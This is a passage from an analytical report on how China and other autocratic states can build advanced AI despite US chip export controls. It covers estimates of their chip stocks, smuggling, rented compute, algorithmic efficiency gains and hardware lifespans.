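# Why autocratic states can build advanced AI despite a Western lead: chip stocks and algorithmic progress

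## The argument and the terms it uses

Advanced AI systems run on large numbers of specialised chips. The United States and its allies hold most of the world's supply, American companies have the strongest models, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the best chips to China. But China and several other autocratic states already have a lot of AI hardware, and better software lets a given chip do more each year. These states can trail the United States for a long time and still build systems that would have been the best in the world a few years earlier.

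The argument for this conclusion has four steps. It concerns compute, meaning the computing power that goes into training and running AI systems.

1. The rival already has a large stock of chips. Two estimates in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the capacity available to China at the equivalent of 2.7 to 2.8 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.
2. Export controls, which require a government licence for certain sales abroad, act mainly on new supply. They can stop the next shipment, but the chips already in Chinese data centres keep running.
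3. The compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls each year, because researchers find better training methods and assemble better data.
4. A country that stays behind therefore still reaches capabilities that once belonged to the leader alone. It reaches them later.

All four steps can hold while the United States keeps its lead.

Chinese buyers have also had time to build up stocks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Chinese firms may anticipate new controls because the Commerce Department takes time to draft them, and general licences can allow some sales to continue after a rule takes effect. In 2020 China's competition regulator also approved an Nvidia acquisition on the condition that the company let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors. Over a longer period, limits on new supply matter more, because chips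 fail and age, and a stock shrinks if nobody replenishes it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that US controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) formalizes the last two steps. It expresses a model's performance as p = f(b), where b is the training budget in operations and f is algorithmic efficiency, the function that turns a budget into performance. Because f improves over time, the same b produces a better model next year. The resulting access effect is that a given level of performance takes a smaller budget, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that every actor, including the one with the largest budget, gets more performance from the budget it has.

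The illustration involves a large investor, a secondary actor with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, nobody can train a model with an unnamed "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to train one, then the secondary actor, and eventually the individual. By then, the large investor has moved on to much better models.

In the full version of the model, cheaper hardware adds to the effect of better algorithms. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A country under chip controls benefits less from cheaper hardware because it cannot freely buy the newest chips. The argument therefore relies on better algorithms, which work on chips the country already has.

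The simple model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone has equal access to better methods, and that actors can use only models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax each assumption. Leading companies have extended their lead by raising their spending faster than others and publishing less about their methods. But the gap narrows when developers release their models for anyone to download, and spies may steal other models.

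A more basic doubt is whether a country short of chips can find better methods at all. Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, reports the view that algorithmic improvements depend on growing amounts of compute to test and apply them. His example is a Chinese laboratory that was developing techniques like those behind OpenAI's video generator Sora, but had only enough compute for clips a few seconds long. By contrast, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations and examined how many of them could still have been discovered under a cap on compute. It concludes that rival states probably already have enough hardware for current algorithmic innovation. The two views can both be right if discovering a method takes far less compute than applying it at full scale.

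### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which is most of the work a neural network requires. Its usefulness depends on its arithmetic speed, how fast its memory can supply data, and how fast it can exchange data with the other chips in a cluster. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips beside the processor.

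Training builds a model and takes a large block of compute, with many chips that must work together, often for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model and requires compute every time the model is used. A country may therefore have enough chips to train a strong model but too few to offer it to everyone who wants it. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had to restrict access to its service after releasing its R1 model in early 2025, presumably because it lacked inference capacity. Algorithmic progress does not always relieve that shortage because, as Hampton points out, many improvements reduce the compute needed for training by using more in inference.

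Data centres contain many types of chip, so analysts convert them to a common unit. The H100-equivalent (H100e) measures a chip's rated speed relative to the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022, so a chip half as fast counts as 0.5 H100e. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, used this unit in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* to estimate a world total of more than 15 million H100e in January 2026.

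H100e leaves out memory and the links between chips, which both matter a good deal for inference. A count in H100e can therefore understate a chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory, and overstate one with fast arithmetic and slow memory. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that includes memory and links. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while plain compute had grown 2.6 times. Developers can also rent chips, and Epoch AI counts the compute they use separately from the compute they own.

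### A lead in compute, in months and in capability

A lead in compute is the ratio of the leader's compute to the rival's. A lead in time, or lag, is the interval between the leader's first model with a given capability and the rival's. The lag that a given compute ratio produces depends on the pace of algorithmic progress.

Suppose the leader trains a model with eight times the rival's compute, and the compute needed for the same result halves every eight months. (Hampton cites an estimate of eight to nine months for language models between 2012 and 2023.) Eight is three halvings, so a rival whose budget never grows matches that model after 24 months. If the compute requirement halves every four months instead, the same eightfold advantage is worth only 12 months. In general:

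lag = halving time × log₂(leader's compute ÷ rival's compute)

The formula uses what the leader spent when it first reached the capability, so the leader's later spending does not delay the rival in reaching it. Each doubling of the rival's budget brings the rival's arrival forward by one halving time. The formula assumes that the rival has the better methods as soon as they exist, and any delay in learning them adds to the lag.

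A lead in capability is the difference between what the two countries' systems can do on a given day. Neither the ratio nor the number of months between them determines its size. Models two years apart may differ a little or enormously, depending on how fast the field is moving. Performance on some tasks also has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues note that software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which bigger budgets improved it almost not at all and others could catch up. In direct competition, however, a small advantage can have a large effect. For example, a trading firm with a marginally faster system may take most of the profit.

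### Absolute and relative capability

At first, the leading country's AI might be the only one that can find the flaws that would let an attacker shut down a power grid. Two years later, a rival's AI might find them too, while the leader's newer system finds subtler flaws that the rival's misses. The rival's relative capability would not have changed, because it would be as far behind as before, but its absolute capability would have grown, because it could now attack the grid.

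A policy that keeps a rival two years behind succeeds if the aim is to stay ahead, but fails if the aim is to deny the rival a capability, because the rival still gets it two years later. Hampton draws this distinction, and describes algorithmic progress as "a potential hole in chip bans" for a government that wants denial as well as a lead. He used the reporting threshold for large training runs in the October 2023 US executive order on AI as a stand-in for dangerous capability, and judged that China might reach the equivalent within a few years through better algorithms, without advanced chips.

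US officials have pursued both aims. An under secretary of commerce expressed the aim of denial in the press release that introduced the first chip controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), speaking of keeping sensitive technologies from China's military, intelligence and security services. The Congressional Research Service describes the effort more as a race, in which the United States tries to sustain its lead in chips and AI and slow China's development of competitive capabilities.

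How much the difference matters depends on whether a lead protects against an older capability. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the optimistic case that actors with more compute will very likely stay more capable even as efficiency improves, and can use their better systems to build countermeasures. This is plausible for the power grid, since the leader has two years to find and repair the flaws. Pilz and colleagues expect countermeasures to work less well where attack is easier than defence. Their example is biology, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one.

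### Which states count as autocratic

An autocratic state is one whose rulers do not face free, competitive elections. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scale from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for its executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but with too little freedom of expression, freedom of association or fairness for them to count as democratic. On this scale, China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are closed autocracies and Russia is an electoral one, and none of the four is close to a boundary between categories. V-Dem counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. That year it moved the United States from liberal democracy to electoral democracy.

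"Western" is a loose term for the countries in the lead. Taiwan and South Korea make advanced chips, Japan and the Netherlands make the tools for producing them, and V-Dem classes all four as liberal democracies. The technical argument applies to any state with enough chips and access to good methods, whatever its type of government. Regime type affects what the state's rulers might do with advanced AI.

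Most of the evidence concerns China, mainly because of its size. In May 2025, by Epoch AI's count, China had 15% of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters, second to the United States, which had about three-quarters. It also has competitive model developers and its own chip designer, Huawei, the only non-US company among the five vendors in Epoch AI's sales estimates. Data centres elsewhere run overwhelmingly on Western chips, as AI Frontiers reports, so findings about China's ability to supply itself do not apply to the Gulf states or Russia.

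### US chip controls from October 2022 to April 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, announced the first controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, goods for Chinese supercomputers, and equipment for making advanced chips. The rules on chips took effect two weeks later and applied to Nvidia's two leading products, the A100 and the H100.

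ChinaTalk explains that the rule judged chips by their arithmetic performance and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia kept arithmetic performance roughly the same and slowed the links. The A800, a version of the A100 for China, exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The H800 was the corresponding version of the H100, and DeepSeek used H800s for its language model.

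In October 2023 the bureau changed its test to use a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which relates that performance to the chip's size. This brought the A800 and H800 under the export controls. *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an additional "gray zone" for chips that fell below the threshold but still defeated the purpose of the rule. Nvidia responded with the H20, which went on sale in February 2024. It has fewer processing cores than the H100 but retains fast HBM, which makes it well suited to inference. AI Frontiers reports that China legally imported around a million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024.

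| Nvidia chip | Design | When US controls reached it |
|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Full versions for the world market | October 2022 |
| A800, H800 | Similar arithmetic speed, slower links between chips | October 2023 |
| H20 | Fewer cores than the H100, fast memory | April 2025 |

In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to HBM itself and to more chipmaking tools. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing in three tiers, with China and Russia in the most restrictive. In May the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule before companies had to comply.

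Nvidia (2025) told investors that on 9 April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China, along with any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or the speed of its links. The government cited the risk that buyers would use such chips in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the requirement also covered the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD.

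Each round of export controls stopped further sales of a chip after Chinese companies had already bought it in quantity, and none recovered the chips Nvidia had delivered. US officials have since partly loosened the rules. They approved H20 sales in the summer of 2025 and opened the stronger H200 to case-by-case review in January 2026.

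## How much AI hardware China, the Gulf states and Russia have

Chinese AI companies get compute from four sources: chips bought from Nvidia and AMD while the sales were legal, smuggled chips, chips made by Chinese firms, and chips rented in foreign data centres. In April 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated the compute from each source and the total.

| Channel | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
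|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

About 1.8 million H100e of the total is physically in China. The rest is in other countries, and Chinese companies could lose access to it.

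### The four channels

ChinaTalk is most confident in the figure for legal purchases, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Chinese buyers acquired about 198,000 Nvidia A100s before October 2022. Over the next year they bought 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, which are versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips. They then bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. AMD sold them far fewer chips.

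Each H20 has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so 1.5 million H20s count as only about 224,000 H100e, less than twice as much as the 116,000 H800s. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at inference, so the table understates how many users H20s can serve.

Huawei supplies more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute, with about 1.25 million chips from two models in its Ascend series. Alibaba, Cambricon, Hygon, Baidu and several smaller firms supply the rest. Company reports give reasonable evidence of how many chips these firms have shipped. The chips' actual performance is less certain, because H100e is based on rated speed and few outsiders have tested large clusters of these chips.

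Rented compute is the largest channel and the least certain. ChinaTalk listed known overseas clusters, including a large one in the Malaysian state of Johor that involves ByteDance and Oracle, and gave each a range of possible sizes. It then applied a multiplier to account for unreported clusters. It also asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their capacity serves companies based in China, but none would say. The US government may not know either. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was still working out how Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips overseas.

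A figure published in October agrees with ChinaTalk's. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, put China's rented compute at about 1 million H100e in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast came out a few weeks before the US government restricted such rentals, so it is probably too high now.

Chinese developers can probably use rented chips abroad for large training runs. The chips in a run must exchange data with each other very quickly, but a developer in Beijing can start a run in Malaysia and wait for the result. ChinaTalk is more doubtful, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader of the article objected on similar grounds to those given here, and suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle.

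ChinaTalk's range for the total runs roughly from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. The four channel estimates are unlikely to all be that far off in the same direction, so if their ranges are right, the range for the total is too wide. But the channel ranges depend on guesses, and ChinaTalk is confident only that its total is within a factor of ten.

China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to a speech on the website of its National Data Administration. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second, about what an H100 performs in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. If the official figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million H100e inside China. If it is for 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast, it equals about 800,000.

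The stock inside China could also grow quickly. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. ChinaTalk had left out pending H200 orders. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so these chips would add about a third to the compute inside China. That is more compute than all the foreign chips Chinese companies had legally bought before would provide. In this case the Chinese government, which wants to rely less on US technology, is holding the chips back.

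### An estimate from demand

A second ChinaTalk analyst instead estimated how much compute China's AI services and training runs need. The calculation has four steps.

1. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generation, surveillance and other inference need about 237,000 H100e running continuously.
2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, since demand falls at night and operators keep some in reserve. This raises the number needed for inference to about 431,000.
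3. Training needs about 128,000 more, for a minimum of roughly 558,000.
4. About 20% of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any given moment, because many are in transit, newly installed or waiting for the next training run. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

Business use is the largest inference category, at about 50,000 H100e. The analyst estimated American business demand, partly from OpenAI's figures on its heaviest customers, and assumed that China's was 40% as large. Serving 300 million casual users who each send a few short queries a day takes only about 1,000 H100e. The analyst was least sure about surveillance and military uses, which leave little public evidence.

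The close match between the two estimates is mostly luck, even though the analysts worked separately, used mostly different evidence and compared numbers only when they had finished. The demand estimate depends on the share of chips in use, which was set at 20% based on conversations and figures that others have proposed. With 10% in use, the estimate would be 5.6 million, and with 30% it would be 1.9 million.

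The calculation also appears to count some idle time twice. If 20% is the share of all chips in use at a given moment, it should apply to the number in use, which is 237,000 for inference plus a yearly average of about 34,000 for training. Dividing that sum by 0.2 gives about 1.4 million, half the published result. The demand estimate is more useful as a minimum. China probably has well over half a million H100e, because its companies could not run their known services and training with much less.

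### Why estimates of China's share differ

Published estimates of China's share of world compute range from 5% to about 14%, mostly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest estimate, that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold by the end of 2025. That figure includes chips that Chinese customers bought from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, but not smuggled chips, rented chips or chips from smaller Chinese makers.

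Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises another estimate of where chips ended up, which Epoch AI published in October 2026 using customs records and data on domestic production. By this estimate, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. The method works because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most chips cross a border before anyone uses them. It can also count smuggled chips if the importer declares them on arrival.

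ChinaTalk's share is the highest because it includes rented compute. It divides 2.8 million by Epoch AI's world total of 20 million H100e and describes the result as about an eighth, though the exact figure is 14%. Adding ChinaTalk's channels one at a time roughly reproduces all three shares:

| Chips included | Running total (H100e) | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
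| Plus other Chinese makers | 1.37 million | 7% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

The 14% share is the best guide to what Chinese developers could use in early 2026. If they lost access to every foreign data centre, they would keep something closer to 9%, and that figure matters most for the argument that export controls don't remove the chips a country already has.

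China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's customs estimate. China's share of compute is lower because it relies more on weaker chips.

All of these shares are well below the American one. Google alone holds about 5 million H100e, by Epoch AI's estimate, almost twice ChinaTalk's entire count. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. It projects a ratio of six or seven to one in 2027 without tighter enforcement. ChinaTalk's count implies a similar ratio, about five to one, if the United States has 72% of the 20 million.

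The shares also go out of date quickly. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a country with 14% of the world's compute that kept all its chips but added none for a year would fall to about 4%.

### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

Smuggled compute is hard to measure because everyone involved has a reason to hide it from US authorities. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave an early median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The analysts modelled smuggling by shell companies that buy small batches from resellers in other countries, and by a real cloud company that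 places large orders and sends part of them on to China. They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers told reporters that they relabelled shipments as tea or toys.

ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025, which gave a median of 312,000 H100e. The same simulation had given 240,000 before US prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, so the case raised the estimate by 30%.

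The most detailed study of chip smuggling into China is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It makes one estimate of the total from chips that disappear from legitimate supply chains and another from chips that appear on the Chinese grey market. A smuggled chip normally does both, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

On the supply side, Epoch AI's database of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025 adds up to about 280,000 H100e. The cases involving Supermicro (about 141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company (about 111,000), make up almost 90% of this. According to press reports, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites, which leaves about 50,000 missing. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and most of the allegations in the database have not yet gone through a court.

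Epoch AI then reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and increases it by a larger amount because investigators and journalists miss many cases. Its central assumption is that they detect about 25% of diverted compute, a choice influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments.

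The detection rate has a very large effect. Suppose that 150,000 H100e of the alleged diversions really did reach China. If investigators detect 25% of the trade, the true total is 600,000. If they detect 10%, it is 1.5 million, and if they detect 80%, it is less than 190,000. This is almost the whole of Epoch AI's 90% range for the supply side, which runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million with a median of 530,000. (The study gives the upper end of the detection rate as 80% in its main text and 60% in a footnote.)

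Epoch AI estimates the grey market by multiplying the number of sellers by the chips each one sells. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, and Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025. Sales per seller range from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI allows for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States had blocked the H20 and, according to the *Financial Times*, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through grey-market sellers, and scales up the result to cover the rest. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

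Epoch AI combines the two results, giving more weight to the supply side, and estimates 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about 3% of world compute and a third of China's. The combined range is narrower than either original range, but it may be too narrow because the same chips can appear in both sets of evidence. For example, the sales the *Financial Times* described may include servers from the Supermicro case.

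Epoch AI's median is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were new, powerful models. About half of the chips it counts for 2025 are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, and each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e. The chip counts are closer, at 466,000 for Epoch AI and 378,000 for ChinaTalk.

The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI based its grey-market model on the same work. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS report, also commented on Epoch AI's draft. Grunewald (2026) concludes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute, compared with 52% in ChinaTalk's count.

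Direct documentary evidence covers far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought for $1.7 million, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS says the true volume is almost certainly higher, since it counted only chips that the documents name. Still, the estimates of several hundred thousand chips depend mainly on a few very large cases and on assumptions about undetected ones.

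### Trade data and Nvidia's admission

Customs records can provide evidence of smuggling even when no smuggler is caught. An exporter who breaks US law has a reason to disguise a shipment when it leaves Malaysia. The buyer has less reason to disguise it on arrival, because selling these chips inside China is legal. Smuggling should therefore leave a gap between the exports Malaysia reports and the imports China reports.

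Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy the equivalent of about 180,000 H100s, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling by all routes.

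*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports a far larger mismatch. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan says it ships to China. Much of this gap arises because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it sends the product. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore counts as Taiwanese only in the Chinese data. The trade category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The ratio therefore shows that goods take indirect routes, but not how many of the shipments are illegal. The same difference in recording could also explain part of the Malaysian gap, if servers assembled in Malaysia passed through another country before reaching China.

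Prices are stronger evidence. Nanos and colleagues calculate that the servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average. Ordinary servers cost far less, so many of these must contain AI chips. The average rose sharply in 2026, and they estimate that the suspicious trade that year was worth $11 billion or more. If all of that money paid for AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it bought about 620,000 H100e, nearly as much as Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025.

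SemiAnalysis also says, based partly on private data, that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts is enough for about a million of them. Outsiders cannot check the private data, but both figures suggest that the April estimates of smuggling are now too low.

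NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He had long denied that Nvidia's most advanced chips were reaching China illegally. He also told senators that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips at its data centres, and that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

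Huang is more guarded in his written testimony. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. He adds that no company can stop smuggling alone, but he gives no number of smuggled chips. The testimony therefore makes it much harder to argue that smuggling is negligible, but it does not help to choose between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e.

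### What a stock of this size can train

A training run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data, so 35% of the rated speed is a reasonable assumption. For 100,000 H100s over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

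100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

This is three times the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in the October 2023 US executive order, and far more than DeepSeek reported for V3, the model behind R1. ChinaTalk cites 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s for that run, or about 3.5 × 10^24 operations at the same 35% utilization. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could repeat that run in 28 hours.

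The largest American training runs are bigger. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that xAI had used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, then the largest run known. The example cluster would need about 165 days to do the same number of operations. American companies have kept building bigger clusters, so larger runs have probably followed, but the companies rarely publish how much compute a model took.

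China has enough compute in total for a run of this size, since 100,000 H100e is less than 6% of what is in the country. But the chips have to be in one place, or at least closely linked, and some are much easier to combine than others. It would take about 670,000 H20s to reach 100,000 H100e, and connecting that many for one run would be extremely difficult. The H800s and the smuggled Hopper and Blackwell chips (Hopper is the generation that includes the H100) are far more suitable, but they belong to many different buyers.

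ChinaTalk estimates that all AI training in China requires about 298 million H100e-hours a year, split among five large companies, ten medium-sized ones, five state or military-linked groups and various specialised projects. If the chips run at 35% of their rated speed, this comes to less than 4 × 10^26 operations, so all these developers together would use less compute in a year than xAI used for Grok 4. The estimate may be low because it scales up from DeepSeek's V3, and newer models probably need more compute.

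Individual Chinese data centres are also smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The Chinese government could probably find enough chips for one very large training run, but it would have to take them from many companies and the services that now depend on them.

### The Gulf states and Russia

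Less is public about how much AI hardware the other autocratic states have, but the customs estimate implies an upper limit. If the United States has 72% of AI compute and China has about 10%, all other countries, including Japan, Malaysia and all of Europe, have only about 18% combined.

The Gulf states buy American chips under US licences, and they plan to buy many more than they are confirmed to have approval for. Fudzilla (2025) reported that Nvidia agreed, during President Trump's visit to the region, to supply the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar with hundreds of thousands of chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, this is up to about 88,000 H100e for each company.

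Microsoft said the same month that it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the Emirates and licences for 60,400 more. Together these equal about 26,000 H100e. The largest project is a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. OpenAI and its partners intend to use 1 gigawatt of it, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. In April 2026 Epoch AI warned that the war in Iran could slow the expansion of data centres and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

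The location of a chip does not determine who controls it. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish between what a country's own companies do and what foreign companies do on its territory, and note that neither by itself gives the government control. In the Emirates, for example, both Microsoft, an American company, and G42, an Emirati one, own chips. The Emirati government could take over either company's chips in a serious dispute, but it would still need US permission to import replacements.

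Russia has very little by comparison. Yandex, its largest internet company, announced three supercomputers in 2021 with a total of 3,776 A100s, or about 1,200 H100e. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, sanctions cut off the legal supply of such chips. Smugglers have since brought some in (Gerut 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). But even 20 times Yandex's announced compute would be less than 1% of ChinaTalk's estimate for China.

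## How long the hardware lasts and how much China can make

Most AI chips in China should keep working for years, though some will fail each year and the rest will fall behind newer ones in speed and power efficiency. Chinese companies can make replacements, but in 2026 a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many they can finish.

### How quickly AI chips wear out

A common estimate is that 9% of AI chips fail each year, a figure that an AFP report on SpaceDaily takes from Meta's work on its Llama models. It comes from a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s, which faults in the processors or their memory interrupted 220 times. Over a year that would be about 1,490 faults, or one for every eleven chips. But a fault that stops a training run does not always destroy the chip, so 9% probably overstates permanent losses. Even if 9% did fail each year and none were repaired, 75% of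 the chips would still work after three years and 62% after five.

Other evidence suggests slower losses. Sean Goedecke notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s. Nvidia began making that chip in 2020. Google says it still runs eight-year-old AI chips at full load. One anonymous commenter described a university cluster that had lost fewer than 20% of its chips in six years, which is under 4% a year. None of this is systematic data, and Amazon's servers may have had chip failures, since a cloud company can replace a failed chip and keep the server.

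A country that cannot buy spares has to hold some chips in reserve. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) followed A100s, H100s and other Nvidia chips in one supercomputer for two and a half years, and projected that larger systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity to cope with failures. Systems with newer chips may need more, since *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that memory errors occur 3.2 times as often on an H100 as on an A100.

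Nvidia cannot service restricted chips in China, according to Techzine's *Illegal Nvidia chips repaired en masse in China*, but local firms do. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reports that about a dozen companies did such repairs. One of them handles up to 500 chips a month, according to The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100*. Seven firms of that size could keep up with a 9% annual failure rate across the roughly 466,000 smuggled chips Epoch AI counts, though some chips will be beyond repair.

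Chips can also become uneconomical while they still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that newer chips do more work per watt, so an owner with a fixed power supply eventually earns more by replacing the old ones. Some critics therefore put a chip's realistic life at two or three years, while Nvidia defends the industry's estimate of four to six.

A newer chip's energy efficiency matters less to an owner who cannot buy it. According to figures in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), Nvidia's B200 performs almost 2.9 times as many operations per unit of energy as an A100, but Huawei's Ascend 910B performs only 1.2 times as many. A Chinese company that can get only the Huawei chip has little reason to scrap a working A100. Electricity is also cheap compared with the hardware. An H100 drawing 1.4 kilowatts uses about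 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs roughly $1,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### A constant stock in a growing world

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Suppose the world's total stock grows at that rate, and a country that starts with 10% of it receives no more chips:

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
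|---|---|---|---|
| World stock (H100e) | 20 million | 50 million | 125 million |
| Country's stock, no failures | 2 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| Share of the world | 10% | 4% | 1.6% |
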